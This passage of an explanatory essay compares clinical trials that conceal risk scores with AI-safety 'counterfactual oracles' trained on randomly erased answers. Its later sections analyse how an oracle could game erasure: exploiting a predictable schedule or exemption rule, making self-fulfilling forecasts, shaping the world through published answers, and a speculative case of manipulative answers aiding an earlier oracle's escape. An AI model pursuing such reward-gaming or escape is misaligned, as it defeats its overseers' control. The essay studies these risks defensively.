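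Kluivers and colleagues roughly estimated the new cutoff's benefits from the data they had. They found that 31.4% of women in the revealed arm and 25.2% in the concealed arm spent little time in hospital, a difference that could be due to chance. The analysis also left out women whom doctors had discharged with scores below 14.7%, which weakens the comparison for the same reason as before.

### Silent alerts

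An alert is a simpler output than a score because it either appears or doesn't. Wright, Schreiber and colleagues (2023), in *A multi-site randomized trial of a clinical decision support intervention*, studied alerts about gaps in patients' problem lists, the part of a medical record that lists current diagnoses. Their software checked test results, prescriptions and other data for signs of 12 heart, lung and blood conditions. If a patient seemed to have a condition that wasn't on the list, an alert suggested adding it.

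Four US health systems randomly assigned their clinicians to an intervention or control arm. The software generated and logged alerts for both arms but displayed them only in the intervention arm. Clinicians added the missing condition in 63,777 of 288,832 cases (22.1%) in the intervention arm and 6,881 of 298,817 (2.3%) in the control arm.

With the hidden log, the researchers could compare the arms on just the cases that set off an alert, visible or silent. Among these, the intervention arm added 9.6 times as many relevant diagnoses as the control arm. Without the log, they could have compared only the total number of relevant diagnoses added in each arm, which includes diagnoses that the software would never have suggested. The ratio for those totals was 4.6.

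However, the log is not enough to determine whether the alerts were correct. The 2.3% is the share of conditions that clinicians recorded, and many patients will have had the condition without a clinician recording it. Wright and colleagues had to check accuracy separately, by reviewing charts before the trial. A stored prediction is useful for testing a model only if someone also records the truth by a method that doesn't depend on the prediction. The same requirement applies to an oracle's automated scoring system.

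More complete lists did not measurably improve care. The researchers checked this at only one health system, where standard measures such as blood pressure control did not differ between the arms after correction for multiple comparisons.

In another trial, patients may have been better off if their clinicians did not see an alert. Acute kidney injury is an abrupt loss of kidney function that doctors often overlook because it causes no symptoms. *Electronic health record alerts for acute kidney injury* (Wilson, Martin and colleagues, 2021) reports a trial that randomized 6,030 patients with the condition at six hospitals in Connecticut and Rhode Island. For half of them, an alert appeared when a clinician who could order treatment opened the record. For the others, the software logged a silent alert, which let the researchers track who opened the record and how often. The alert reported an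 injury that blood tests had already detected, so the silent log contained no forecasts to check.

Overall, the alerts made no difference. Within 14 days, 21.3% of patients in the alert arm and 20.9% in the usual-care arm had died, needed dialysis or developed a more severe injury. But at the two non-teaching hospitals, which had 765 patients in the trial, 15.6% of the alert arm died, compared with 8.6% of the usual-care arm.

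Wilson and colleagues could not explain the extra deaths. Clinicians who saw the alert ordered intravenous fluids slightly more often, but neither the fluids, medication nor the number of other alerts accounted for the difference. The researchers had planned to compare the hospitals, but they grouped them by teaching status only after seeing the results, so they treat the finding as a hypothesis for further study. The finding should still be taken seriously, because 8.6% of comparable patients at these hospitals had died in the two years before the trial. This suggests that the difference came from harm or bad luck in the alert arm rather than good luck in the usual-care arm.

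Non-randomized studies have tended to be more favorable to these alerts. *Automated Electronic Alert for the Care and Outcomes of Adults* (2024) reports that seven of ten non-randomized trials found better patient outcomes, while the results of three earlier randomized trials were less encouraging. In *Electronic Alert Systems for Patients With Acute Kidney Injury*, Chen, Lee and colleagues (2024) combined 13 studies with 41,837 patients and found no reduction in deaths with alerts, though kidney injury worsened in fewer patients.

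### Randomizing whole clinics

In the kidney trial, the same clinicians treated patients from both arms, so they could have learned from the visible alerts to recognize the condition in everyone. Wilson and colleagues made the trial 20% larger to allow for this. They acknowledge that a larger sample makes a small effect easier to detect but does not correct the underestimate that such learning causes. Another option is to assign everyone at a clinic to the same arm.

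*Machine Learning Prediction and Reducing Overdoses With Electronic Health Record Nudges (mPROVEN)* (Gellad, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial of this kind at 181 primary care practices run by UPMC, a health system based in Pittsburgh. Each week, a model estimates patients' risk of an opioid overdose in the next three months. At a third of the practices, clinicians see a flag in the record of anyone above a set risk level. At another third, they see the flag and get prompts, for example to prescribe naloxone, which reverses overdoses, or to justify a high opioid dose. The remaining practices provide usual care.

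The software still identifies high-risk patients at the usual-care practices. These patients enter the trial at the first visit where an alert would have appeared, so the same rule selects patients in every arm. If doctors at those practices had picked the high-risk patients themselves, they would probably have chosen different people, and the arms would not have been comparable.

The cost of this design is that patients at one practice tend to resemble each other and to get similar care, so each one adds less information than an independently randomized patient would. For practices of equal size, statisticians estimate the loss with the formula

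design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here m is the number of patients per practice, and ρ is the share of the variation in outcomes due to differences between practices. Gellad and colleagues assumed an average of 8 patients per practice and a ρ of 0.01, which gives a design effect of 1.07. Their 800 patients would provide about as much information as 750 randomized individually. With 100 patients per practice and a ρ of 0.05, the design effect would be almost 6, and 800 patients would provide only about as much information as 134 randomized individually.

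For four months before the trial, the researchers ran the flags and prompts silently at every practice, which let them check the model and count the alerts clinicians would receive. A silent period conceals every score, so it covers all kinds of patients and needs no random draw. But it ends when the alerts go live, and its results become less relevant as prescribing habits and the patient population change. A randomized concealed arm runs alongside the visible scores, so its outcomes stay current throughout the trial.

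The trial had enrolled 798 patients for its main analysis by May 2025, and the researchers expect results by mid-2027. The main outcome is a three-point score for safer prescribing. Overdoses are too rare for a trial of this size to detect a difference between arms, and the usual-care arm will probably have too few to show much about the model's accuracy.

### Staggered introduction

A health system that has already decided to introduce a score everywhere may still agree to randomize the starting dates, a design called a stepped-wedge trial. Manz, Parikh and colleagues (2020) used this design at nine University of Pennsylvania cancer clinics in *Effect of Integrating Machine Learning Mortality Estimates With Behavioral Nudges to Clinicians*. A model estimated patients' risk of dying within 180 days, and clinicians received lists of their highest-risk patients with reminders to discuss their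 prognosis and priorities with them.

The researchers divided the clinics into eight groups. No group used the system for the first four weeks, and then two groups started every four weeks, in random order. The software compiled the lists from the beginning but did not send them to a clinic until that clinic's starting date. These conversations took place in 3.6% of visits by high-risk patients before the lists went out and 15.2% afterwards.

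In this design, visits with visible scores come later on average than those without, so any general trend over time could look like an effect of the score. The two groups of visits also differ in their mix of clinics. Gastrointestinal cancer clinics contributed 624 visits from before their starting date and 2,770 from after it, while clinics for myeloma, a blood cancer, contributed 2,592 and 707. Manz and colleagues adjusted for clinic and time period, and the estimated increase remained 11.6 percentage points.

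Conversations with patients who were not on the lists also became more common, rising from about 0.8% to 2.8% of their visits. The researchers suggest that clinicians who received the lists had begun to think about mortality risk more generally. A clinic that starts using a score may therefore change its care even for patients whose scores nobody sees.

A staggered introduction is a poor way to check long-range predictions. In this trial, the last two groups started using the lists after 16 weeks (112 days), but the model predicted deaths over 180 days. Even a patient they saw on the first day could return within those 180 days, after the clinic had started using the lists. So none of the hidden predictions could be tested against an outcome that the system had certainly not affected. The concealed period has to last at least as long as the prediction period, plus the time it takes to enroll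 enough patients.

### Trials that vary only how a score appears

Some trials randomize how a risk score is displayed without concealing it from anyone. Walsh, Ripperger and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Model–Guided Clinical Decision Support for Suicide Screening*, tested a model that estimates the risk of a suicide attempt within 30 days. When a patient at one of three types of neurology clinic scored 2% or more, the software chose at random between a pop-up that interrupted the clinician's work and a passive notice in the record's side panel. Clinicians decided to screen the patient for suicide risk in 121 of 289 visits (42%) with the pop-up and in 12 of 307 visits (4%) with the passive notice.

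This is good evidence that pop-ups prompt more screening, but it does not show what would have happened without the score. To estimate that, Walsh and colleagues had to use data from the previous year, when clinicians at the same clinics documented a risk assessment in 8% of visits by similar patients. During the trial, they did so in 22% of visits with the pop-up and 4% with the passive notice. Clinics can change in a year for many reasons, so comparisons with the previous year are weaker evidence than the randomized comparison.

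The passive-notice group is not equivalent to a concealed arm, even though clinicians seldom acted on the notice, because some clinicians will have seen it and could have responded without recording their response. Selecting only the visits where clinicians took no action would introduce the bias that Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues warn about.

A concealed arm would have helped explain the trial's outcomes. The average score was a little over 3%, which implies 18 or 19 suicide attempts among the 561 patients within 30 days, but the researchers found none. The model may have overestimated the risk for neurology patients, some attempts may have gone unrecorded, or clinicians who saw the scores may have prevented them. Prevention is an unlikely explanation for the patients with the passive notice, few of whom were screened, but the trial cannot rule it out. Concealing the scores from clinicians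 in one arm would have ruled out that explanation there.

### Why trial data rarely go back into the model

Of the trials described here, only PRERISK is known to have used its concealed arm to reassess a score. The researchers changed the score's cutoff but not its formula. Retraining the model would have required refitting the formula to the concealed arm's measurements and outcomes.

One obstacle is that many trials mainly measure what clinicians do, whereas the models predict what happens to patients:

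| Trial | What the model predicts | Main outcome of the trial |
|---|---|---|
| Kluivers and colleagues | Complications of preeclampsia | Complications, and time in hospital |
| Ahmad and colleagues | Death within a year | Death within a year or return to hospital within 30 days |
| Gellad and colleagues | Opioid overdose within three months | Safer prescribing |
| Manz and colleagues | Death within 180 days | Conversations about serious illness |
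| Walsh and colleagues | Suicide attempt within 30 days | Decisions to screen for suicide risk |

Researchers have good reason to measure clinicians' actions, since an alert can change prescriptions within weeks and a few hundred patients may be enough to detect the change. Deaths and overdoses take longer to accumulate. But a record of prescriptions or conversations can't be used to retrain a model that predicts deaths. Researchers who also want to retrain the model on data from the concealed arm have to follow patients until the predicted event has had time to occur, even if the trial's main question is settled sooner.

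Trials also end, whereas an oracle's erasure events would continue. After a trial, a hospital that keeps the score will usually show it for every patient, so it no longer observes outcomes unaffected by the score.

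## Matching a concealed score to an erasure event, and how withheld answers leak

Operators who keep erasing a few of an oracle's answers are in effect running a concealed arm that never closes. The parts of the two designs pair off as follows:

| Concealed-score trial | Counterfactual oracle |
|---|---|
| A patient | A question |
| The patient's risk score | The oracle's answer |
| The concealed arm | The unread episodes, which erasure events create |
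| The registry or medical record that supplies the outcome | The automated scoring system |
| The share of patients assigned to the concealed arm | The erasure probability, ε |
| Usual care | Whatever people do when no answer comes |

Both designs estimate the outcome given that nobody saw the prediction. In a trial, this is the risk without the score, f(x), and for an oracle it is E(F|E). If F is a yes-or-no event, coded as 1 or 0, its expected value is its probability, so the two expressions mean the same thing:

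f(x) = P(outcome occurs | features x, score unseen)

E(F|E) = P(outcome occurs | question asked, answer unseen)

A developer who refits a risk model to the concealed arm by minimizing squared error makes the same calculation as an oracle's operators when they train it on unread episodes. Both can trust the result because the random draw does not depend on the patient or the question.

Both quantities describe a world in which people still act. *Ethical considerations of use of hold-out sets in clinical prediction model management* (Chislett, Aslett and colleagues, 2024) points out that patients in a holdout set can have all the same treatments as other patients, and only the score is missing. Likewise, when an oracle's answer about a share price is erased, investors go on trading, relying on company reports, rumors and other people's forecasts.

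### Where the match fails

A trial usually measures the effect of showing a score, so its analysts compare the two arms. An oracle's operators need outcomes for training, and they use only those from unread episodes. Chislett and colleagues similarly distinguish control arms from holdout sets. A holdout set is mainly used to keep a model accurate.

An oracle's operators could also measure the effect of showing answers by logging the outcomes of read episodes, provided they kept the log out of the training data. For the 26 fictional companies, the logged profits would be 30% above the trained oracle's predictions.

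The designs also differ in whether the random assignment must be hidden from the predictor. A risk model gives a patient the same score in either arm, so researchers can assign the patient first and compute the score afterwards. They hide upcoming assignments from people, because a doctor who knew that the next score would be concealed might hold back a patient who seemed especially ill. An oracle's designers assume that it maximizes its reward, so they have to hide the draw from the oracle as well.

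The reward is zero in a read episode, whatever the answer. The reward therefore restrains these answers only because the oracle can't distinguish read episodes from unread ones when it answers. Suppose the operators erase every tenth answer on a fixed schedule. The erasure rate is still 10%, but an oracle that has worked out the schedule can answer every tenth question accurately and say anything on the other nine. A partial clue weakens the restraint in proportion to how much it lowers the chance of erasure. If answers given on Fridays have a 0.1% chance of erasure instead of 10%, an error on a Friday reduces the oracle's expected reward by only a hundredth as much.

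The oracle therefore has to commit to its answer before the draw. The question must also contain no clues about the outcome of the draw. The scoring system needs a source for the true value, and if the operators arranged one only for questions they planned to erase, its presence would reveal the outcome.

In the Arbital article, Christiano doubts that researchers will ever need a cryptographically secure random number generator for this purpose. That is reasonable for current training methods, but the counterfactual oracle is meant to be safe even if it is extremely capable, and using a secure generator takes almost no extra effort.

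Bengio and colleagues hope to train a predictor that, like a risk model, has no preference about what happens. One of their requirements is that the outcomes of published predictions never influence which later version the developers select. Operators of an erasure scheme could easily break this rule. If they trained several oracles only on unread episodes but then kept the one whose published answers came true most often, they would again be selecting for self-fulfilling answers.

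Trial researchers read the concealed scores once the outcomes are known, as the PRERISK team did, but under Armstrong and O'Rourke's rules nobody ever reads an erased answer. A commenter in the online discussion *Problems with Counterfactual Oracles* objects that this prevents people from checking whether the oracle has tampered with the scoring.

Auditing a withheld answer after the episode ends seems compatible with the design, because the reward is already fixed and the oracle gains nothing from having the answer read. The auditors would be exposed to whatever the answer contained, but so are the readers of any published answer. They would also have to keep the answer secret if it was relevant to other questions still awaiting an outcome.

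Showing one patient's score seldom affects whether another patient develops a blood clot. But an oracle's questions may all concern the same economy or epidemic, and a wealthy reader who acts on one answer can move a share price. This makes it harder to keep an oracle's answers from affecting the outcomes used to test them.

### What a leak does to the estimate

A withheld prediction leaks if it, or another prediction like it, still affects the outcome. Take the patient whose risk is 50% without the score and 30% once clinicians see a score of 50%. If the score reaches clinicians in 30% of withheld cases, the observed risk in the concealed arm is

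0.7 × 50% + 0.3 × 30% = 44%

The trial then measures an effect of 14 percentage points instead of 20, so the score looks less useful than it is. A model retrained on the concealed arm outputs 44%, and its output settles at about 45% after further rounds with the same leak. Leaks pull the estimate toward the value naive updating would produce, which is 36% for this patient.

If analysts discarded the cases that leaked, the remaining patients would be healthier than average, because clinicians are more likely to track down a missing score for a patient who worries them.

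Analysts do better to keep every case and correct the average. If they know that 30% of cases leaked, and a leaked score has the same effect as a displayed one, they can divide 14 by 0.7 to recover the 20 points. This correction is enough for a trial that reports one average effect, but it is less useful for training an oracle because it doesn't show which individual outcomes the leak changed.

### Clinicians who learn the score's habits

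A clinician who sees enough scores begins to notice what produces a high one. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues use the example of ASPRE, which estimates a woman's risk of preeclampsia from ultrasound scans in early pregnancy and helps doctors decide whom to give aspirin. An obstetrician who has seen several hundred ASPRE scores may start prescribing aspirin to unscored women whose scans resemble those that received high scores.

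The analysis of holdout sets assumes (B1) that the treatment and outcomes of patients without scores do not depend on how many such patients there are. Learning breaks this assumption because clinicians get more practice with the score when fewer patients go without it. A small holdout set would then misrepresent usual care more than a large one.

Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues do not consider this a serious problem. If the new habits last, they have become part of usual care, and the next score should estimate risk under that care, as it would after any other change in medical practice. Where this might matter, they suggest assigning each clinician or hospital only scored patients or only unscored ones.

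However, the reassurance requires the habits to last, while the remedy requires them to fade before the next period, when a clinician who has been using scores may be assigned to unscored patients. A designer therefore needs some idea of how long the habits last. Keeping the same hospitals unscored permanently would avoid the problem, but Chislett and colleagues warn that a model trained on unrepresentative hospitals will be less accurate elsewhere.

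Another remedy is to give the unscored patients dummy scores, based on expert opinion instead of data, and not tell clinicians which scores are real. Clinicians then have no reason to imitate the real score when treating these patients. But they will act on the dummy scores, so Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues suggest this only where a dummy score leaves patients no better or worse off than no score.

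The equivalent for an oracle is a simple stand-in that publishes fixed predictions, which Rubi and Johannes propose for a related design in *Underspecification of Oracle AI*. The stand-in has a similar drawback. Suppose the operators replace each erased answer about the fictional companies with the average baseline, 12.5. A company with a baseline of 20 would then make 21.5 (70% of 20 plus 60% of 12.5), and one with a baseline of 5 would make 11. The oracle would learn these figures instead of the baselines.

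People can also learn an oracle's habits, so a trader who has read hundreds of its answers may be able to guess an erased one. Stored predictions make this learning detectable. If aspirin prescriptions in the concealed arm follow the hidden scores more closely each month, clinicians are probably learning to imitate the score. Software could similarly compare traders' own forecasts with the erased answers without showing the answers to anyone. Closer agreement doesn't prove imitation, though, because forecasters may also improve independently.

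### People who ask again

A clinician whose screen shows no score may enter the patient's details into an online calculator, and an oracle's user may put the erased question to a second oracle. Armstrong and O'Rourke forbid consulting a second oracle in this way. If E₁ and E₂ are the two oracles' erasure events, the operators want to know E(F|E₁, E₂), the expected outcome when nobody reads either answer. But the first oracle is rewarded for predicting E(F|E₁), which is a different number if people usually read the second oracle's answer.

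The fictional companies show how different it can be. Take a baseline of 20, and suppose that both oracles have an erasure probability of 10% and that people consult the second only after the first one's answer has been erased. The second oracle learns only from episodes in which both answers go unread, so it predicts 20. When people read that prediction, the profit is 26. This happens in nine out of ten of the first oracle's training episodes, so the first oracle learns to predict

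0.1 × 20 + 0.9 × 26 = 25.4

If the operators instead keep asking the same oracle until they get an answer, people have always read one of its answers by the time the outcome arrives. The prediction then settles at 35, the same value that naive updating reaches, so the operators gain nothing from the erasures.

Rubi and Johannes expect that operators will want an answer to every question and may rephrase the ones that were erased. An answer can also leak through a related question. For example, anyone who knows how many shares a company has can work out its share price from a forecast of its total market value.

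Armstrong and O'Rourke's design lets several questions share one erasure event, which solves this problem if the operators group related questions together. To do that, they have to recognize the connection in advance, which is easy for a share price and a market value but harder for a manufacturer's profits and its suppliers' orders.

The second question may also come later. Suppose the operators ask every month what a share price will be at the end of the following January. Erasing the first answer achieves little if people read the next one. If each answer has an independent 10% chance of being erased, the chance that the next 11 are all erased is one in 100 billion. An erasure therefore has to apply to every answer to the question until the outcome is known, like concealment in a trial.

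Operators can use logs to detect repeated questions. A jump in visits to the online calculator after scores are withheld, or in questions to other oracles after an erasure, suggests that people are looking for the missing prediction elsewhere. The most direct remedy is software that blocks the question, and anything closely related to it, until the outcome is known, but this works only for systems the operators control.

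### Several oracles with separate draws

Even if nobody asks an oracle the same question twice, other oracles may have published answers to it. A commenter on Wei Dai's post describes several groups that each build a counterfactual oracle and don't coordinate the random draws that decide when answers are hidden. In each oracle's training episodes, its own answer is hidden but the others' answers are usually public. The oracles therefore learn from outcomes that other oracles have influenced, and may make self-fulfilling predictions.

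If five oracles each have an independent 10% chance of erasure, all five are silent in only 0.1⁵ of episodes, or one in 100,000. The table shows the consequences for a fictional company with a baseline of 20. It assumes that the public responds to the average of the visible predictions and that each oracle trains on all its own unread episodes.

| Oracles | How often all are silent | Share of one oracle's unread episodes in which the others are silent too | Prediction settles at |
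|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 10 | 100% | 20 |
| 2, separate draws | 1 in 100 | 10% | 31.7 |
| 3, separate draws | 1 in 1,000 | 1% | 34.6 |
| 5, separate draws | 1 in 100,000 | 0.01% | 35.0 |
| 5, one shared draw | 1 in 10 | 100% | 20 |

Even two oracles are enough to remove most of the benefit of erasure. Training only on episodes in which every oracle was silent would fix the predictions, but with five oracles there would be almost nothing to train on. For all five to be silent in a tenth of episodes, each would have to withhold about 63% of its answers if they were withheld independently. With a shared draw, made after all the oracles commit to their answers, people see either all of the answers or none, so each oracle would have to withhold only 10%.

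Rubi and Johannes illustrate the problem with two AI companies whose counterfactual oracles both forecast semiconductor prices. Each oracle assumes that nobody will see its own forecast but that people will see the other one. If one forecast would not come true once published, the other oracle predicts something different, and the first adjusts its forecast in response. Only self-fulfilling forecasts leave neither oracle with a reason to change. Removing one oracle from a large group hardly changes what the public reads, so each member acts like an ordinary oracle.

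They conclude that the only sure way to avoid this is to have each oracle predict a world in which oracles do not and cannot exist, and that nobody knows how to train for such a world. A shared draw is a partial substitute. Oracles still exist, but real episodes in which all the participants are silent supply training data.

Getting everyone to participate may be difficult. A company that broke the agreement and published during a shared silence would have the only forecast available, which could be very valuable. Rubi and Johannes also note that there is no clear line between an oracle and an ordinary forecasting system. But not every forecaster has to be silent. If an analyst would publish the same forecast whatever the oracles said, that forecast is part of the background, like a doctor's own judgment in usual care. Forecasters cause trouble if they respond to the oracles or have learned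 from them.

A hospital would have the same problem if it used several models to predict one outcome and randomized each model separately. It could avoid this by randomizing each patient once, then showing or withholding all the scores for that outcome together. To check for a leak, analysts can take the cases where one model's score was withheld and compare outcomes by how many other predictions were visible. If the outcomes differ, the other predictions are having an effect.

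In a discussion of Armstrong and O'Rourke's work titled *Oracle paper*, a reader raised a stranger possibility that a shared draw does not address. An oracle might treat its own answer as evidence of what similar oracles answered before it. Giving a manipulative answer would then raise its estimate of the chance that an earlier oracle did the same, escaped, and is about to release it before the shutdown. Hiding the current answers can't remove this incentive, because the earlier oracle would already have escaped. But the argument applies only to an oracle that reasons about its counterparts in this way.

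### Reactions to the missing answer

People may react to a missing prediction even if they never learn what it was. A clinician may take a blank score to mean low risk, or may examine the patient more carefully to compensate. If a score usually appears in every record, clinicians will notice when it is missing. Alerts largely avoid this problem because clinicians seldom see one anyway, so they can't tell a withheld alert from a case that triggered none.

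Heitzig's mathematics includes an empty answer, which can be understood as a refusal, and uses people's reaction to it as the baseline for having no information. In practice, a refusal may convey information. For example, the system that Bengio and colleagues propose can decline to give a prediction if it estimates that releasing it would add too much risk of harm.

Suppose a system like this blocks 1% of its answers as dangerous and erases 10% of the rest at random. Someone who receives an unexplained blank can then infer about a 9% chance that the answer was blocked. If the question was whether a bank would fail, that chance could be enough to make depositors withdraw their money.

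Telling people that the answer was withheld at random would prevent this inference, but it would also confirm that an answer exists, which might encourage them to look for it elsewhere. The notice therefore works best with a block on repeated questions.

In *Oracle paper*, another reader suggested letting the oracle assume that all its future answers would be ignored as well as the current one, so the operators would not have to stop anyone from asking again. Armstrong replied that this makes the oracle predict a very unlikely world. If a user asks n times, the chance that every answer is erased is εⁿ, and by then the user will probably be behaving like someone very frustrated. With ε at 10%, five erasures in a row happen once in 100,000 tries. The oracle's answer would describe what people do after five erased answers, which may be very different from what they would do if they had never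 asked. Armstrong preferred to reduce the number of repeated questions.

Operators can measure how people react to a withheld answer by adding a third randomized group. One group sees the answer, one sees a notice that it was withheld, and one doesn't know the question was asked. A difference in outcomes between the last two groups comes from the notice. A hospital could do the same by removing the score field at some clinics.

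The best remedy may be to make sure nobody is waiting for the answer. Software could put questions to the oracle on a fixed schedule and show people only the answers that are not randomly withheld. Like clinicians in a trial of silent alerts, people would then not notice a particular missing answer and react to it. This would not work for urgent questions that people think of themselves.

### Answers people have already read

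An erasure removes the influence of one answer, but earlier answers may still be affecting the world. A patient in this year's holdout set may have had a high score last year and still be taking drugs that a doctor prescribed because of it. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues allow that current treatments may change future patients, but they do not model the long-term effects. They can count lasting changes as drift, as they can with clinicians' habits. Drift is the gradual change in patients and medicine that makes retraining necessary.

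That is the right approach for a clinician, who wants to know the patient's risk now, with last year's drugs already taking effect. But the concealed arm can't show what the hospital's patients would be like if it had never used the score.

An oracle's earlier answers are also a safety concern. Suppose a forecast published in January persuades a company to build a factory, and in July the operators erase the oracle's answer about the company's output. The oracle is right to take the factory into account in July. But its published answer has changed the outcome of an unread episode, and the oracle is rewarded for unread episodes. An oracle that planned across episodes could use its published answers to make the world easier to predict, and so earn more reward in later unread episodes. Erasing the July answer does not prevent this, because people have already read the January one.

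Training on a fixed dataset, as Bengio and colleagues propose, does not remove the earlier influence either, because the data may include the effects of predictions that people read before data collection ended.

To detect lingering effects, operators can check whether outcomes depend on how long answers on a topic have been withheld. If profits in the first month of withholding differ from those in the sixth, and nothing else has changed, earlier answers are probably still having an effect. Separate monthly draws at 10% would produce six such months in a row only once in a million tries, so operators would need to draw once for a longer period, withhold answers throughout, and train only on outcomes from the end of it. Hospitals could conceal a patient's scores for several years in the same way. Some effects, such as a factory that has already been built, would outlast any practical withholding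 period.

### Patients who had a score but no treatment

Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues warn against learning f from patients whose scores clinicians saw but did not act on, because usual care includes treating some patients, and because clinicians choose whom to leave untreated partly based on factors the model doesn't include. If hospitals could learn f from these patients, all these precautions would be unnecessary.

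Suppose 200 patients look identical to the model, but doctors can see that 100 of them are frail. Treatment lowers a frail patient's risk from 70% to 30% and a robust patient's risk from 30% to 10%. Without a score, doctors treat half the frail patients and none of the robust ones. Eighty of the 200 have the outcome, so f is 40%. When doctors see the score, they treat all the frail patients and half the robust ones. The 50 untreated patients are then all robust, with a risk of 30%, so a model trained on them would give an estimate 10 points too low.

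A more sophisticated method uses records of who was treated. Analysts could survey doctors about how often they would treat such patients without a score, and then reweight the observed risks to match. In this example, doctors would treat 25% of the patients. With the score in use, the observed risk is 23.3% among treated patients and 30% among untreated ones, so the estimate is

0.25 × 23.3% + 0.75 × 30% = 28.3%

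That is even further from 40%. The weights are correct, but the score has changed which patients are in each group. None of the untreated patients are frail now, whereas a third would be without the score.

Recording frailty would not solve the problem either. With the score in use, doctors treat every frail patient, so the hospital has no data on what happens to frail patients without treatment. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues note that randomness in doctors' decisions would help only if there were a lot of it.

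The same reasoning applies to published answers that people seem to have ignored. Readers may ignore a forecast because they already expected that outcome, or because they have private information against it. In either case, the question differs from those where people acted on the answer.

Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues accept one ready-made comparison group, the patients of doctors who have chosen not to use the score, provided that both the patients and the doctors' way of practicing are typical. An oracle that forecasts share prices can't have such a group, because a share has the same price for people who read the forecast and people who didn't.

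## Every kind of question needs a chance of being withheld

Random withholding produces cases in which nobody saw the prediction, but only among the kinds of cases where the prediction has a chance of being withheld. Positivity is the requirement that every kind of case has such a chance.

Let e(x) be the probability of withholding the prediction in a case with features x, so that the erasure probability ε is the average of e(x) over all cases. Formally, positivity requires

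e(x) = P(withheld | x) > 0

for every x that occurs and for which people will rely on the prediction. To measure the effect of showing the prediction, a designer also needs e(x) < 1, so that some similar cases have visible predictions. Zivich, Cole and Westreich (2022), in *Positivity*, use a stricter condition, under which the probability must stay above a fixed minimum. A chance of one in a billion is above zero, but no hospital would ever collect data from it.

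### Exempt cases

A kind of case may have no unread outcomes because a rule exempts it from withholding, or because the random draw happened not to pick it. Zivich and colleagues illustrate how hard these are to tell apart with a sample of 246 people, in which all 15 people of one type took a certain action. People of that type may have had no alternative, or each may have had a 1% chance of doing otherwise and none did. Zivich and colleagues call the second possibility unlucky, but if each person had that 1% chance, all 15 would still take the action about 86% of the time. The designer of a withholding scheme can avoid this uncertainty by recording e(x) for every case.

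More data will eventually fill a gap left by chance, but not one left by a rule that exempts some kinds of question from being withheld. *Conducting descriptive epidemiology and causal inference studies using observational data* gives the example of stroke patients who arrive more than 24 hours after the stroke, whom guidelines generally exclude from clot-dissolving treatment. A registry could add a million of these patients and still not show what the treatment would do for them.

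A model trained without the exempt cases still produces predictions for them, by extrapolation. Suppose a hospital grades severity from 1 to 10 and always shows the score for grades 8 to 10. The risk without the score rises by 5 percentage points per grade up to grade 7, then climbs much faster. A straight line fitted to the unread cases misses the change:

| Severity | Risk without the score | Model's estimate | Risk when doctors see the score |
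|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 35% | 35% | 25% |
| 8 | 50% | 40% | 38% |
| 9 | 70% | 45% | 44% |
| 10 | 90% | 50% | 51% |

The model is least accurate for the sickest patients, but the error doesn't show in the hospital's records. Treatment happens to lower these patients' risk to about what the model predicts, so the model looks accurate. A doctor who used it to decide whether a grade 10 patient could go without extra treatment would think the risk without it was 50% when it was 90%.

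A more flexible model would not solve this. Zivich and colleagues considered a random forest, a flexible machine learning method, for their sample. With a minimum group size of ten people, it filled the gap using data from other types of people, but with a minimum of five, the calculation could divide by zero.

A hospital that must exempt some patients can limit its claims to the others, or report a range for all its patients. If it exempts 10% of patients and finds an average risk of 5% among the rest, the overall average is between 4.5%, if no exempt patient would have the outcome, and 14.5%, if all of them would.

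If an oracle can recognize which questions are exempt from withholding, it loses the incentive to answer them accurately, as it does when it can predict the draw. If the operators exempt urgent questions, they remove that incentive when readers have the least time to check an answer.

Exempting questions from withholding based on the prediction itself is worse. A hospital might decide always to show scores above 80%. An ordinary risk model won't exploit that rule, but an oracle could by answering 81% to every question. Its answers would then always be read, and a read episode earns a reward of zero, which is also the best possible score under squared error. Choosing the exempt questions before the oracle answers prevents this.

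### Rare cases

Even without exemptions, the draw may select too few cases of some kinds. The chance that the operators withhold no scores among n cases of a kind is (1 − e)ⁿ. If e is 1% and n is 100, that is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. The chance doesn't fall below 5% until n reaches 299.

A few unread outcomes are not much better than none. A group that makes up 0.5% of 100,000 cases has 500 members, and withholding 1% of predictions yields about five unread outcomes. If the group's true risk is 20%, there is a one-in-three chance that none of the five has the outcome, and a model could learn that such patients are safe. Estimating their risk to within 5 percentage points takes about 246 unread outcomes, which would require 4.9 million cases at this rate.

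Zivich and colleagues add that more data cannot fill every gap if the features include a continuous measurement, such as exact age, because there may be no two identical cases. Developers then have to assume that similar cases have similar risks. Age bands and diagnoses are a reasonable starting point for judging which patients are similar. It is harder to judge which of an oracle's questions are similar enough for one to stand in for another.

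The operators could draw in batches, collecting the oracle's answers to 100 questions of one kind and then erasing exactly one at random. Each answer would still have a 1% chance of erasure, but the chance of erasing none would fall from 37% with independent draws to zero. The oracle has to commit to all 100 answers before the draw, so batching suits questions that can wait. If the operators instead published answers one at a time, an oracle with data on an erasure could predict with certainty that people would read every remaining answer in the batch.

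### How ε affects a comparison

Suppose operators want to compare read and unread outcomes across N cases, and the outcomes in each group have variance σ². The average of the εN unread outcomes has variance σ²/(εN), and the average of the (1 − ε)N read outcomes has variance σ²/((1 − ε)N). The variance of the difference is the sum of the two:

(σ²/N) × (1/ε + 1/(1 − ε))

The factor in the second pair of brackets is smallest when ε is 0.5, which is one reason trials such as PRERISK use two equal arms. The table shows the number of cases needed at other values of ε to match the precision of 1,000 cases split evenly.

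| ε | Variance factor | Cases needed | Predictions withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4 | 1,000 | 500 |
| 0.1 | 11 | 2,778 | 278 |
| 0.05 | 21 | 5,263 | 263 |
| 0.01 | 101 | 25,253 | 253 |

If the hospital randomly withholds the score for half of 10,000 patients with a risk of about 20%, it can measure the effect of showing the score to within about 1.6 percentage points. If it withholds only about 1% of scores (ε = 0.01), the margin is about 7.9 points, so it could easily miss an effect of 5 points.

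However, as ε falls, the number of withheld predictions needed falls toward 250, even though the total number of cases needed rises steeply. When ε is small, precision depends almost entirely on the number of withheld predictions, so a service with millions of cases can use a small ε, but one with a few thousand cannot. How many predictions are worth withholding also depends on what is lost by withholding each one. Training an oracle uses only the unread outcomes, so it needs an average of 1/ε cases for each outcome it can use.

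### Different probabilities for different groups

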